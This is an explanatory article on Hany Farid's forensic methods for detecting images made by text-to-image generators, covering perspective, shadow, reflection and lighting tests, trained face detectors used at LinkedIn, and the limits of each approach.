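# Hany Farid's research on detecting images made by text-to-image generators

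## How can geometry and light show that a picture is not a photograph?

Hany Farid is a computer scientist and one of the founders of digital image forensics, the study of how to tell authentic images from altered or invented ones. Since 2022 he has applied its methods to text-to-image generators, models such as DALL·E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion that make a picture from a written prompt. Some of this work uses trained detectors, which learn from labelled examples to separate real images from generated ones. The older part uses physics-based tests, which check whether an image obeys a stated rule of geometry or light. For example, in a photograph of a sunny street, every shadow must point back to the same sun.

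Farid came to the subject long before AI could make convincing pictures. He recalls in *From the darkroom to generative AI* that his interest began when he noticed a copy of the US Federal Rules of Evidence in a library returns cart. Its definition of an "original" photograph covered any accurate, readable output of a digital file, which he found vague. He joined Dartmouth College in 1999, when forgers still worked by hand in programs such as Photoshop. His research there gave US law enforcement and courts a means of authenticating digital media, according to Dartmouth's *Hany Farid Awarded McGuire Prize for Digital Forensics Work* (2026). He turned to physics because of a forgery from the 2004 presidential election, according to Longreads' summary of a profile in *Science*. The picture showed the candidate John Kerry beside the actress Jane Fonda at an anti-war protest, and Farid reasoned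 that two people from different photographs should show detectable differences in lighting.

Farid moved to the University of California, Berkeley, in 2019 and returned to Dartmouth in 2026, according to Dartmouth's faculty page, *Hany Farid*. He also has a commercial interest in detection. IT Brew's *What Hany Farid knows about defending against deepfakes* identifies him as founder and chief science officer of GetReal Security, which analyses media for signs of AI generation.

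### Why a generator might get the physics wrong

A conventional computer graphics program is given the shape and position of every object in a scene, the lights, and a virtual camera, and it calculates what that camera would record. The calculation follows the geometry of a real camera, so the perspective, shadows and reflections are correct, and a rendered image can pass a physics-based test without being a photograph.

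Generative adversarial networks (GANs) and diffusion models both learn the statistical regularities of a large collection of pictures. Neither contains an explicit three-dimensional model of the scene, the lighting or the camera. A GAN consists of two neural networks. One produces images, the other is trained to distinguish them from real ones, and the first improves until the second can no longer do so reliably. A GAN usually covers a single category, such as faces or bedrooms. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. It makes a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step, guided by the written prompt.

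Text-to-image generators have no explicit model of a scene, so Farid predicted in *Perspective (In)consistency of Paint by Text* (2022) that their pictures might not keep to the exact geometry of natural scenes. He then tested this on DALL·E 2. ("Paint by text" was his name for text-to-image generation.) He has since put the claim more strongly, and PetaPixel's *Three Ways to Spot a Fake, AI-Generated 'Photo'* (2025) quotes him as saying that "AI fundamentally doesn't model the physics and geometry of the world". The cautious version is easier to defend, because a network with no explicit model of space could still learn from enough photographs where edges and shadows belong, a possibility Farid allowed for in 2022. The missing scene model is a good reason to look for physical errors, but only measurement can establish that they occur.

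Such errors could also persist because viewers seldom notice them. Farid's 2022 papers cite vision research on this point, including an experiment he published with Mary Bravo in 2010. Participants judged whether the shadows in computer-rendered scenes of simple shapes were possible. They were almost always right when shadows ran in opposite directions, but their accuracy was close to chance when the shadows came from two lights on the same side of the room.

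More realistic scenes did not help much. In *Can people detect errors in shadows and reflections?* (2019), Nightingale, Wade and colleagues, including Farid, showed 102 online participants a rendered city street. They told participants to assume a single light source, pointed out one lamppost, and asked whether its shadow agreed with the others. Participants answered correctly 61% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and caught only 46% of the wrong shadows. For reflections in a building's glass front, accuracy was 50% when the reflection matched a street sign 7 metres from the true position, 62% for the same displacement from a more helpful viewpoint, and 73% from that viewpoint when the displacement grew to 10 metres. *Estimating lighting direction in scenes with multiple objects* suggests that people judge the direction of light from a few objects, however many the scene contains, which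 may explain why they struggle with lighting.

The shadow and reflection experiments show that people miss such errors, but because they used conventional graphics, they don't show how often generators make them. The results give analysts a reason to mark points and measure instead of judging by eye.

Failing one of these tests is evidence that no camera recorded the scene as shown, although editing a real photograph can cause a failure as easily as using a generator can. Passing proves much less because, as Farid acknowledges, forensic methods cannot distinguish a flawless fake from a real photograph.

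### Perspective and vanishing points

A vanishing point is the point in an image where lines that are parallel in the scene meet. If a camera with focal length f sits at the origin and looks along the Z axis, a scene point (X, Y, Z) appears in the image at (fX/Z, fY/Z). Dividing by the distance Z makes distant objects appear smaller and makes receding parallel lines converge.

The convergence follows from a short calculation. Take a line that starts at (X₀, Y₀, Z₀) and runs in the direction (a, b, c). The point t steps along it appears at

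$$\left(\frac{f(X_0+ta)}{Z_0+tc},\ \frac{f(Y_0+tb)}{Z_0+tc}\right).$$

As t grows, the starting point matters less, and the image point approaches (fa/c, fb/c). This expression doesn't include the starting point, so all lines with the same direction converge on the same vanishing point, wherever they lie in the scene. If c is zero, the lines are parallel to the camera's sensor, so they stay parallel in the image and their vanishing point is at infinity.

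Farid sets out four rules:

1. Parallel lines that recede from the camera converge at one vanishing point, which may lie outside the picture.
2. Parallel lines on parallel planes share a vanishing point. If a box sits square to the floor tiles, its edges have the tiles' own vanishing point.
3. The vanishing points of all lines on one plane fall on a single line, the vanishing line.
4. Parallel planes share a vanishing line. If a box sits at an angle to the tiles, its top edges have vanishing points of their own, but these still fall on the floor's vanishing line.

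Two lines always meet somewhere unless they are parallel, so a single pair of edges cannot fail. The test needs a third line, or another vanishing point for comparison. Three or more hand-marked lines rarely cross at exactly one spot, and Farid therefore estimates the point **v** that lies closest to all of them. Suppose line i passes through the point **p**ᵢ, and **n**ᵢ is a vector of length one perpendicular to the line. The distance from **v** to the line is the size of **n**ᵢ·(**v** − **p**ᵢ), and the least-squares estimate minimises the sum of the squared distances over all m lines:

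$$E(\mathbf v)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(\mathbf n_i^{T}(\mathbf v-\mathbf p_i)\right)^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\mathbf v=\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf n_i\mathbf n_i^{T}\right)^{-1}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf n_i\mathbf n_i^{T}\mathbf p_i .$$

The formula works unless all the lines are parallel. Farid uses perpendicular distance, rather than vertical or horizontal distance, so the tilt of the lines does not affect the answer. Small misses can come from imprecise marking or slight lens distortion, while large ones probably mean the scene is physically inconsistent. The paper gives no numerical cut-off between small and large, so the analyst has to judge.

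In an invented example, a picture contains a tiled floor and a kitchen counter, with positions in pixels and y measured upwards. One floor line passes through (0, 0) and (200, 100), and a second, parallel to it in the scene, passes through (800, 0) and (600, 100). Their equations are y = x/2 and y = 400 − x/2, so they meet at (400, 200). The floor lines that run in another direction meet at (1200, 200). Both vanishing points have a height of 200, so the floor's vanishing line is y = 200.

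The counter appears to line up with the first set of tiles. One of its edges passes through (0, 100) and (160, 160), and the other through (0, 40) and (160, 120). The lines through these points, y = 100 + 0.375x and y = 40 + 0.5x, meet at (480, 280), about 113 pixels from (400, 200), where edges that line up with the tiles should meet. Even if the counter actually stands at an angle to the tiles, its vanishing point should fall on the line y = 200, because a level counter top is parallel to the floor. The edges instead meet 80 pixels above that line.

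Lowering the mark at (160, 120) by two pixels moves the crossing to about (533, 300), a shift of 57 pixels, so the crossing's exact position is unreliable. But careless marking seems unlikely to explain the gap. To bring the crossing down to the vanishing line by moving that mark vertically, the analyst would have to raise it by 16 pixels, which is a large mistake on a sharp edge.

### Cast shadows

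The geometry of intersecting lines also applies to shadows. Light travels in straight lines, so a point on a shadow, the matching point on the object and the light source lie on one line in the scene. A camera without lens distortion records that line as straight. An analyst can draw lines from several shadow points through their matching object points and extend them. If a single light produced the shadows, the lines meet at the image of that light, which usually falls outside the frame. This is true whatever the distance of the light or the shape of the surface on which the shadow falls.

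Which way to extend the lines depends on where the light is. When the light is in front of the camera, its image lies in the upper half of the image plane, and each line runs from the shadow through the object towards it. When the light is behind the camera, Z is negative, so the signs of fX/Z and fY/Z flip. The image of the light then falls in the lower half, and each line runs from the object through the shadow. A sun behind the photographer can therefore appear below the ground, but Farid (2015) cautions in *Photo Forensics* that this is not evidence of forgery. If the light is directly above or below the camera's centre, the lines are parallel and meet at infinity. The shadows are physically plausible if the lines meet at a common point in any of these cases.

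It can be hard to tell which point on a rounded object cast a given point on its shadow. In *Exposing Photo Manipulation with Inconsistent Shadows*, Kee, O'Brien and Farid (2013) therefore replaced the single line with a wedge wide enough to contain every plausible match. Shading on a surface that curves away from the light gives a looser constraint, which confines the light to one half of the image plane. They then used linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to search for a light position that satisfies all the constraints, once for a light in front of the camera and once for a light behind it. If neither search succeeds, at least one shadow conflicts with the rest.

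Kee and colleagues tried this on a 1969 moon-landing photograph whose shadows conspiracy theorists had called impossible, and found a region where a single light would explain all of them. A frame from an insurance commercial failed the test because the shadow of a boy in mid-air did not fit the light on his parents and the house. Using wide wedges reduces the risk of calling a genuine photograph fake, but it also means the test misses some inconsistent shadows.

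The method assumes one dominant light, which is reasonable outdoors in sunshine. Indoors, separate lamps may light separate parts of a room, so an analyst can compare only shadows that clearly share a source.

### Reflections in a flat mirror

The reflection of each point in a flat mirror appears straight behind the glass, as far behind it as the point is in front. The lines joining points to their reflections are therefore perpendicular to the mirror and parallel to one another. When the camera views the mirror at an angle, these lines converge in the image at a vanishing point, as the edges of floor tiles do. If the line from one object to its reflection misses the point where the others meet, that reflection is inconsistent with the rest of the scene.

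O'Brien and Farid developed the reflection test for edited photographs in *Exposing Photo Manipulation With Inconsistent Reflections*. The test also applies unchanged to generated images. FlowingData's *Poor geometry in deepfake images* (2026) shows an example from *Science* in which the lines between a figure and its reflection do not converge.

Shadow and reflection tests both depend on correctly matching points on an object to the same points in its shadow or reflection. In *Photo forensics from lighting shadows and reflections*, Farid recommends using distinct features, such as the corner of a cube or the tip of a cone. When the lines drawn through matched points are nearly parallel, a small error in marking them moves their intersection a long way. Lens distortion bends straight lines into curves, so the analyst may have to correct it before drawing lines for these tests or for locating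 vanishing points.

### Lighting environments

The lighting test relies on a matte surface looking brighter where it faces the light more directly. For one distant light, the brightness of a point on the lit side is **L**·**N** + A, where **N** is the surface normal (a vector of length one that points straight out of the surface), **L** represents the light's direction and strength, and A is the ambient light.

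Few scenes are that simple. Sky, walls and extra lamps all contribute, and Farid (2022), in *Lighting (In)consistency of Paint by Text*, therefore uses a fuller model from earlier work in computer vision. It treats brightness as a weighted sum of nine fixed patterns, called spherical harmonics, each evaluated at the surface normal:

$$I(\mathbf N)=\pi\, l_{0,0}Y_{0,0}(\mathbf N)+\frac{2\pi}{3}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} l_{1,m}Y_{1,m}(\mathbf N)+\frac{\pi}{4}\sum_{m=-2}^{2} l_{2,m}Y_{2,m}(\mathbf N).$$

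The Y terms are the patterns and the l terms are their weights. The pattern Y₀,₀ is constant and represents ambient light. If the normal is (x, y, z), three patterns are proportional to x, y and z, and represent light from the left or right, above or below, and the front or back. The remaining five are proportional to xy, yz, xz, x² − y² and 3z² − 1, and capture finer variation with direction. The nine weights together make up the lighting environment, a summary of how much light reaches an object from each direction.

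Recovering the weights is another least-squares problem. The normal and the brightness at one pixel give one linear equation in nine unknowns. Nine pixels with sufficiently varied normals are enough to solve for the weights, and more pixels average out noise. If each row of a matrix A holds the nine patterns (with their constants) at one pixel, and **b** lists the brightness values, the estimate is **l** = (AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ**b**.

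The difficulty lies in finding normals from a flat picture. A sphere supplies them directly. Near the centre of an image with a narrow field of view, a sphere appears almost exactly as a circle. With centre (cₓ, c_y) and radius r, the normal at pixel (x, y) is

$$\left(x-c_x,\ y-c_y,\ \sqrt{r^2-(x-c_x)^2-(y-c_y)^2}\right),$$

scaled to length one. (The preprint prints the last minus sign as a plus.) For faces, software can fit a three-dimensional model to a single image. Where no such model is available, an analyst can fall back on the outline of an object, where the normal has no depth component, and estimate a reduced environment from five of the nine patterns.

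Farid compares the weights for objects within one picture, which should match if the same distant lights reach them all. He also compares the weights for generated pictures with those for photographs of similar subjects. This second comparison is statistical, because unusual lighting may be rare in photographs but is not impossible. A real mismatch between neighbouring objects, however, breaks the lighting model's rule that their weights should match.

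That rule holds only under the model's assumptions. The lights must be far away compared with the size of the scene, since a nearby lamp lights two neighbours differently. The surface must be matte and convex, so that it casts no shadow on itself. Its reflectance must be uniform, because the calculation treats a dark patch of paint as a lack of light. Even where these conditions hold, fitting three-dimensional models takes time and sometimes manual correction, as Farid concedes in *Photo forensics from lighting environments*. The test is therefore better suited to examining one disputed picture closely than to screening millions.

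## What did Farid find when he measured generated pictures?

Farid applied the line tests to DALL·E 2 in June 2022, after OpenAI gave him access. He chose prompts that would produce receding lines, cast shadows and mirrors, and analysed 25 pictures of each kind.

### Kitchens, cubes and a toy dinosaur

The kitchen prompt was "A photo of a kitchen with a tiled floor." Some details of the cabinets and counter tops were wrong, but the perspective looked right at first glance. The floor's perspective was right, with the parallel lines between the tiles meeting at one vanishing point to within a few pixels. The edges of the counter top seemed to line up with the tiles, but they met at a different point. That point was not on the floor's vanishing line, so a counter set at an angle to the tiles cannot explain the mismatch. Farid found the same pattern in all 25 kitchens.

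To test shadows, Farid asked DALL·E 2 for "three cubes on a sidewalk photographed on a sunny day". The shadows were crisp and looked roughly right for a single sun, and they disappeared when he changed "sunny" to "cloudy". But the lines joining the shadows to the cubes did not meet at a common point in any of the 25 sunny pictures. Many of these shadows still looked plausible, though others were visibly the wrong shape for a cube or separated from their cube.

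Farid describes generated pictures as "locally consistent, but globally inconsistent". A patch of floor is in correct perspective, and a single cube may have a believable shadow. The errors appear between distant parts of the picture, which should share one vanishing point or one sun. In *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!*, Sarkar, Mai and colleagues (2023) suggest that this happens because accurate perspective and shadows require fine details to match across long distances in the image. A generator can line up a floor tile with the tiles next to it, but it has no such guide for a counter top across the room.

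Mirrors gave the worst results. The prompt was "a photo of a toy dinosaur and its reflection in a vanity mirror", and in 22 of the 25 pictures the reflection was obviously disconnected from the scene. Farid drew lines on two pictures with more believable reflections, and both failed the test. Prompts with other objects and mirrors produced similar errors. *Photo forensics from lighting shadows and reflections* includes a DALL·E 2 picture that Farid considers typical. Its shadows are inconsistent with one another, some reflections are missing or impossible, and the shadows inside the mirror point in exactly the wrong direction.

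He presumed that mirrors fared worst because reflections are less common in the training images, but he did not count them. Two later projects are relevant to this guess because they trained diffusion models on extra pictures of mirrors. In *Reflecting Reality*, Dhiman, Shah and colleagues (2024) rendered 198,204 images of objects in front of mirrors and used them to train a model that fills in a missing part of a picture. With these examples alone, the model still drew a misshapen baseball and a lopsided chair in the mirror. It improved when the researchers also supplied a depth map, which records how far away each visible point is.

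In *MirrorVerse*, Dhiman, Shah and Babu (2025) kept the depth map and made the training scenes more varied. They moved and rotated the objects, added scenes with two objects, and finished training with real photographs of mirrors. The new model drew more accurate reflections than its predecessor, but the team also retrained more of the network, so better data may not account for the whole gain. These results support Farid's view that training data matters, though the need for a depth map suggests that scarce data is only part of the problem.

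### What 25 failures out of 25 can establish

The 25 failures are strong evidence that DALL·E 2 usually breaks the perspective rule when given the kitchen prompt. If fewer than 89% of its kitchens broke the rule, a random sample of 25 would have had less than a 5% chance of containing only failures. The result is weaker evidence about generated pictures in general, because Farid acknowledges that he explored only a "tiny subset" of the possible prompts, though he reports similar results from other prompts.

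The study's main weakness is that Farid did not put real photographs through the same procedure, so the results include no false positive rate, the share of real images that a test wrongly flags. He also does not report how far the counter tops' vanishing points fell from the correct position, so readers cannot compare those distances with ordinary marking error.

Farid also marked the floor tiles in the same pictures, and their lines agreed to within a few pixels, so his marking was not generally careless. But a counter top has only a few edges, while a tiled floor has many long lines, so the counter top's vanishing point is harder to locate. Measuring a large enough set of real kitchens would have settled the matter. Even if 25 photographs had all passed, a false positive rate of up to 11% would still be plausible by the same calculation. The missing control matters least for the mirrors,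 because most of those errors were visible without measurement.

Sarkar and colleagues did compare real and generated images, using other generators. They used software to caption real indoor and outdoor scenes, then used the captions as prompts so that the real and generated images would show similar things. They trained a conventional classifier on the pixels and concentrated on images that it could not classify correctly. Three other classifiers did not use the pixels. One used the outlines of objects and their shadows, another used the line segments in the image, and the third used a map of how each part of the image is oriented relative to the horizon.

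In the main tests, these classifiers had AUCs between 0.72 and 0.97. AUC is the probability that a classifier rates a randomly chosen generated image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5. On images where the pixel classifier did no better than chance, the best geometric classifier reached 0.82 on indoor scenes and 0.84 on outdoor scenes.

This is good evidence that the geometry of generated pictures differed from that of photographs. It does not provide the missing error rate for Farid's test, because a classifier can use any difference between the two sets. For example, if generated rooms contained fewer lines, a classifier could use that difference without finding a broken rule. Sarkar and colleagues found that simple statistics of this kind beat chance but did worse than the full classifiers.

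### The lighting on garden spheres

In July 2022 Farid turned to lighting, and this time he included photographs. He generated 50 pictures with the prompt "a photo of a concrete sphere in a garden" and found 50 photographs by searching the web for a similar phrase. The photographs came mainly from garden-supply stores, so they were very probably real. He removed pictures in which the sphere was cut off, partly hidden or uneven in appearance.

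Farid cropped each picture and marked the sphere's approximate centre and radius by hand. Software then estimated which edge pixels belonged to the sphere's outline and refitted the circle to them, repeating both steps until the centre and radius each changed by less than half a pixel. After smoothing out blemishes in the concrete, Farid estimated the nine weights of the lighting environment. One of these is the ambient weight, and he divided the other eight by its size so that bright and dim pictures would be comparable.

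For each of the eight weights, Farid compared the median for the generated spheres with the median for the photographed ones. The two sets of medians had an R² of 0.80, on a scale from 0 (no linear relationship) to 1 (a perfect one). In both the generated and the photographed images, the light came mostly from above and from behind the camera, where photographers usually want it.

The largest difference was in the weight for light arriving from both in front of and behind the camera. Its median was 0.09 for the generated spheres and −0.13 for the photographs. All the weights also varied more among the generated pictures than among the photographs.

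The photographs make this study better controlled than the one on perspective, but it still does not show how well lighting would identify a single fake. The 0.80 is based on eight pairs of medians, which can agree even when individual pictures do not. Giroux, Hilliard and colleagues (2026) note in *Shedding Light*, about a similar comparison of their own, that a generator whose errors fall evenly on both sides of the truth will look accurate in the medians. To calculate a detection rate, Farid would have had to set a threshold and count how many spheres in each group fell beyond it.

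The difference in front-and-back light also needs care, because a picture shows only the half of a sphere that faces the camera. Over a whole sphere, the nine lighting patterns do not overlap mathematically. Over the visible half, some of them do. If z is the part of the surface normal that points towards the camera, the patterns for front-and-back light are proportional to z and 3z² − 1, and their overlap is proportional to

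$$\int_0^1 z\,(3z^2-1)\,dz=\tfrac14,$$

whereas the same integral from −1 to 1 is zero. The least-squares method still gives the right weights if the surface is perfectly matte and even. A little gloss or texture, however, can shift brightness from one weight to another. Giroux and colleagues warn of a similar overlap between the ambient weight and the simplest front-to-back weight, and consider the front-to-back direction the least reliable of their measurements.

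This problem also affects photographs, so it would not by itself create a difference between the two groups. But DALL·E 2's concrete may have had a different surface from real concrete, so some of the gap between 0.09 and −0.13 may have nothing to do with lighting.

### Five spheres in one garden

The generated spheres varied widely, so Farid checked whether the lighting was consistent within a single picture. He made 10 images with the prompt "a photo of a garden with gray matte spheres scattered on the ground" and estimated the lighting on five spheres in each. Comparing every pair of spheres within each image gave 10 comparisons per image, or 100 in total. This time he did not adjust for brightness, because distant lights should reach every sphere in a garden equally.

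| Weights compared | R² between spheres in the same picture |
|---|---|
| Ambient light | 0.54 |
| The three simple directional patterns | 0.69 |
| The five finer patterns | 0.65 |

Farid suggests that the low figure for ambient light may come from spheres of different shades, since a darker sphere and a dimmer light have the same effect on the measurement. Among the other weights, the two for front-and-back light agreed least. This matches the first experiment, but front-and-back light is also where the measurement is weakest.

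Farid concluded that lighting matched less well within a picture than between generated and photographed pictures, where R² was 0.80. The two kinds of figure are not comparable, because the 0.80 is based on medians of 50 spheres, which remove most of the random error in the individual estimates. The within-picture figures compare only two spheres, so they include all of that error.

Measurement error alone could produce an R² close to the one Farid found. Suppose the lighting in every picture were perfectly consistent, but error made up a fifth of the variation in the estimates. The estimates for two spheres in the same picture would then have a correlation of 0.8, and R², the square of the correlation, would be 0.64. Nobody knows how large the error was in Farid's study, but such errors can be appreciable even on real objects. When Giroux and colleagues used two methods to estimate the direction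 of light on real spheres, the results differed by a median of 9.35 degrees.

The figures could also be too high. The 0.69 combines three weights that tend to differ from one another in any garden, because daylight usually comes from above, so even two spheres from unrelated pictures would show some correlation. Farid could have addressed both problems by measuring groups of spheres in real photographs and pairing spheres from different pictures. The experiment shows that the estimates disagreed, but not how much of the disagreement DALL·E 2 caused.

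Spheres are an easy case because their outlines give the surface normals directly. Giroux and colleagues also criticise the study for covering only outdoor scenes and for relying on manual work that is hard to repeat at scale. Farid saw no reason to think his results were peculiar to the pictures he analysed, because the scenes were so ordinary, but he left open whether they would hold for other indoor and outdoor settings. He wrote that to find out, researchers would have to pair photographs with generated images across many settings, using objects of known shape.

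### Generated faces

Faces are a more useful test for forensic work, because disputed pictures often show people. In *A Geometric and Photometric Exploration of GAN and Diffusion Synthesized Faces* (2023), Boháček and Farid compared real faces with faces from GANs and diffusion models. They fitted a three-dimensional model to each face and used the model's surface to estimate the lighting, much as Farid had done with spheres. They also measured the eyes and mouth in the flat image, because these had traditionally been hard for generators to draw accurately.

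In *Photo forensics from lighting environments*, Farid summarises the lighting results. The nine weights for diffusion faces deviated significantly from those for real faces, while GAN faces were "nearly indistinguishable" from real ones. He shows this in two scatter plots but gives no detection rate or measure of the deviation's size. The summary does not cover the eyes and mouths.

The GAN result complicates Farid's explanation for the errors, because GANs also lack an explicit three-dimensional model of the scene. A network can evidently learn realistic lighting for faces from photographs alone. This may be easier for a GAN trained only on faces, which has a much narrower task than a generator that must draw anything a user describes. A lighting test that works on one kind of generator may therefore be useless on another. Farid concludes that analysts need a variety of methods, and notes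 that another of his techniques worked on GAN faces but not on diffusion faces.

He also reports relatively large differences in lighting between neighbouring faces or objects in pictures made by diffusion models, though viewers would not always notice them. For a single disputed picture, such a mismatch is more useful evidence than unusual lighting.

Farid argues that a forger would find such errors hard to correct even after learning about them. The brightness of each point on a face depends on the direction of the lights and the shape of the face, but most photo editing is done in two dimensions. A forger who brightens one cheek, for instance, must also repaint the nose and forehead to match the same set of lights. The argument is sound for retouching by hand, although Farid offers no experiment to support it. It is weaker for software that alters the lighting directly, and Giroux and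 colleagues list several generative models built to do that.

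## What do trained detectors add, and where do they fail?

Physics-based tests are too slow for a platform as large as LinkedIn, which had more than 900 million members in 2023 and took action on 21.6 million fake accounts in the first half of 2019. So Farid worked with LinkedIn staff on trained detectors, which score each picture automatically.

Farid calls physics-based tests and similar checks "hypothesis-driven". An analyst can show exactly where a picture fails one of these tests, but newer generators may produce images that pass. Trained detectors are "data-driven", and can pick up differences that nobody thought to look for. But they often do badly on images from generators they weren't trained on. They may also rely on faint pixel patterns that disappear when someone resizes or recompresses the file. Nicholas Carlini and Farid showed in 2020 that an attacker can fool some of them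 with changes too small to see.

### The aligned eyes of GAN faces

The first LinkedIn detector combined the two approaches. StyleGAN, a series of face generators from the chipmaker NVIDIA, learned from photographs aligned so that the eyes were always in the same position, and the faces it generates share that alignment. In *Exposing GAN-Generated Profile Photos From Compact Embeddings* (2023), Mundra, Aniano Porcile and colleagues, including Farid, averaged 400 StyleGAN2 faces and got a distinct face with almost perfectly sharp eyes, while the average of 400 real profile photos was nondescript.

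To turn this regularity into a test, they shrank each picture to 128 × 128 grey pixels and rebuilt it from a small set of ingredients:

$$\hat{\mathbf x}=\boldsymbol\mu+\sum_{j=1}^{128}\alpha_j\mathbf b_j .$$

Here **μ** is the average StyleGAN face, the **b** terms are 128 basis images learned only from StyleGAN faces, and the α terms are their weights. The sum reproduces a StyleGAN face well but a typical profile photo badly, so a small reconstruction error ‖**x** − **x̂**‖ suggests a fake. The team also tried an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each picture to 128 numbers and reconstructs it from them.

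With the threshold set to flag 1% of real photos, the autoencoder's error identified 86.0% of StyleGAN3 faces. A simple classifier trained on the 128 numbers did better, flagging 99.5% of generated images across all three StyleGAN versions. Farid explains in *Photo forensics for AI-generated faces* that the real photos the classifier wrongly flags happen to match StyleGAN's alignment.

The method failed on diffusion models, which do not share this alignment. The reconstruction test caught only 0.9% of Stable Diffusion faces, about the same share as it flagged among real photos. It caught 68.2% of faces from Generated.photos, a service that uses a different GAN. (A later paper by the LinkedIn group gives this figure as 86.0%, which is the StyleGAN3 score in the original paper.) Cropping was another weakness. When Mundra and colleagues trimmed up to 12 pixels from each edge and enlarged the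 result, even a classifier retrained on cropped faces caught only 78.8% of StyleGAN3 images.

### A broader detector for profile photos

The LinkedIn group's next detector was a network that learned its own cues for both GAN and diffusion faces. In *Finding AI-Generated Faces in the Wild*, Aniano Porcile, Gindi and colleagues (2023) trained it on 30,000 real profile photos and 30,000 generated faces. The real photos came from accounts with at least 30 days of activity and no sign of being fake. The generated faces came from three versions of StyleGAN, two of Stable Diffusion, and DALL·E 2.

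The researchers started with EfficientNet-B1, a network already trained to recognise objects in ordinary photographs. They left its 7.8 million parameters unchanged and trained only new scoring layers, which turn its output into a number between 0 (probably real) and 1 (probably generated). They set the threshold so that the detector flagged 0.5% of real faces as generated.

| Source of the generated faces | True positive rate |
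|---|---|
| Generators used in training | 98.0% |
| Unseen generators, combined | 84.5% |
| EG3D (a GAN) | 99.5% |
| Generated.photos (a GAN) | 95.4% |
| Midjourney (a diffusion model) | 19.4% |

The combined figure of 84.5% overstates how well the detector handles unfamiliar text-to-image generators. The paper gives no separate score for the fourth unseen generator, Stable Diffusion XL. Even if the detector had caught every one of its faces, a simple average of the four would be only 78.6%, so the combined figure must give extra weight to the easier GAN faces. The detector had already trained on plenty of GAN faces, so the Midjourney result is a better warning of what can happen with a new text-to-image generator.

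Aniano Porcile and colleagues suggest adding the missed images to the training set. That probably helps, but only after the new generator is in use. In WashU's *Model uses real image to train AI to look for fakes* (2026), the researcher Dhakal says that a new generator's pictures can circulate before anyone has used them to train a detector.

The detector worked fairly well after JPEG compression, which discards fine detail to make files smaller. It detected 94.3% of generated faces at JPEG quality 80 and 88.0% at quality 60. Shrinking did more damage, and performance fell quickly when the team reduced test images and enlarged them again to the original 512 × 512 pixels. Training a separate detector for each size recovered much of the lost performance, with a true positive rate of 91.9% at 128 × 128 pixels but 44.1% at 32 × 32.

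These scores come from a model that LinkedIn had already replaced when the paper appeared, and the group says it did not use that model to take action against members.

### Did the network learn the structure of a face?

The detector identified none of the generated pictures without faces, even when they came from generators in its training set. Aniano Porcile and colleagues took this as a sign that it had learned something specific to generated faces, rather than a pixel pattern that a generator leaves in every image.

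They supported this idea with a test borrowed from research on human vision. People are worse at recognising upside-down faces, and turning the faces upside down also lowered the detector's true positive rate, from 98.0% to 77.7%. Mirroring them left to right made no difference. They also estimated each pixel's influence on the score and found that the most influential pixels were mainly on the face and other skin.

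The 0% result is weak support, however, because an imbalance in the training data could explain it more simply. Every generated picture contained a face, but some of the real photos did not. The network could have learned to treat any picture without a face as real, regardless of the cue it used to judge faces. The group considers this imbalance the most likely reason for the result.

The other tests are more informative, though none is decisive:

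- **Small images:** A separate detector for each size may use a different cue at each size. The original detector's rapid decline on shrunken images suggests that it relied at least partly on fine detail.
- **Compression:** The training set included compressed pictures, so the network had a chance to learn to tolerate JPEG damage.
- **Upside-down faces:** Networks that train on upright pictures may respond differently to inverted textures as well as inverted faces. The detector also still caught more than three-quarters of them.
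- **Influential pixels:** A generator could leave a telltale texture in skin without making any error in the structure of the face.

The evidence suggests that the detector used something more robust than the faintest pixel noise, but it does not establish that the detector used facial structure. Retraining it without the faceless real photos would be a fairer test.

### Why a third of the flags could be wrong

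Even a false positive rate of 0.5% can make many of a detector's flags wrong, because real profiles usually far outnumber fake ones. Suppose a platform checks a million profiles, of which 1% have generated faces. At a true positive rate of 98%, the detector catches 9,800 of the 10,000 fake profiles. It also flags 0.5% of the 990,000 real profiles, or 4,950. About a third of its 14,750 flags are therefore wrong.

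In general, if p is the share of fakes, T the true positive rate and F the false positive rate, the share of flags that are wrong is

$$\frac{(1-p)F}{pT+(1-p)F}.$$

| Case, for a million profiles | Fakes caught | Real photos flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% fake, known generators | 9,800 | 4,950 | 34% |
| 1% fake, all from Midjourney | 1,940 | 4,950 | 72% |
| 0.1% fake, known generators | 980 | 4,995 | 84% |

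Mundra and colleagues warn that even small error rates can be prohibitive on a large network. A detector's flag is a good reason to look more closely at an account, but poor grounds for closing it automatically. Physics-based tests could help analysts examine some disputed pictures. They are less useful for profile photos, which rarely show floor tiles, mirrors, several cast shadows or neighbouring objects whose lighting can be compared.

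### Combining geometry with learned cues

Sarkar and colleagues combined the approaches by training detectors on geometry. On their full test set, the detectors that used lines, perspective and shadows had AUCs of 0.97, 0.95 and 0.85, compared with 0.96 for the one that used pixels.

These geometric detectors also struggled with unseen generators. Sarkar and colleagues trained them on pictures from the generator Kandinsky and tested them on three others, using captions from more recent photographs. For indoor scenes, the AUCs were:

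| Unseen generator | Lines | Perspective | Shadows | Pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixArt-α | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| DeepFloyd | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.73 |

The pixel classifier did best each time, and the geometric classifiers were close to chance on DeepFloyd. A classifier trained on perspective may learn only how one generator tends to break the rules of perspective, even though those rules apply to every camera.

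Combining cues helps most when they fail on different pictures. Sarkar and colleagues' counts show considerable overlap between shadows and the other two cues, although they describe shadows as complementary. On indoor Stable Diffusion XL pictures that the pixel classifier found difficult, the shadow classifier caught 67% of those that the line classifier caught, but only 47% of those that the line classifier missed. If the two made their mistakes independently, these percentages would be about equal. At least one of the three classifiers caught 98% of the pictures, but the shadow classifier added only 1.5 percentage points to what the other two caught. The counts omit real photographs, so they do not show how many false alarms would result from labeling a picture as generated whenever any one classifier does.

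Farid combines cues by hand. In the TED talk *How To Spot Fake AI Photos*, Farid (2025) examined a generated picture of four captured soldiers, beginning with its noise. He separated the faint noise from the picture's visible content, then applied a Fourier transform, which measures the strength of repeating patterns at each scale and direction. The noise from a real dog photo and a generated one looked similar, but the transform of the generated one had a star-like pattern. The transform of the soldier picture's noise had the same pattern.

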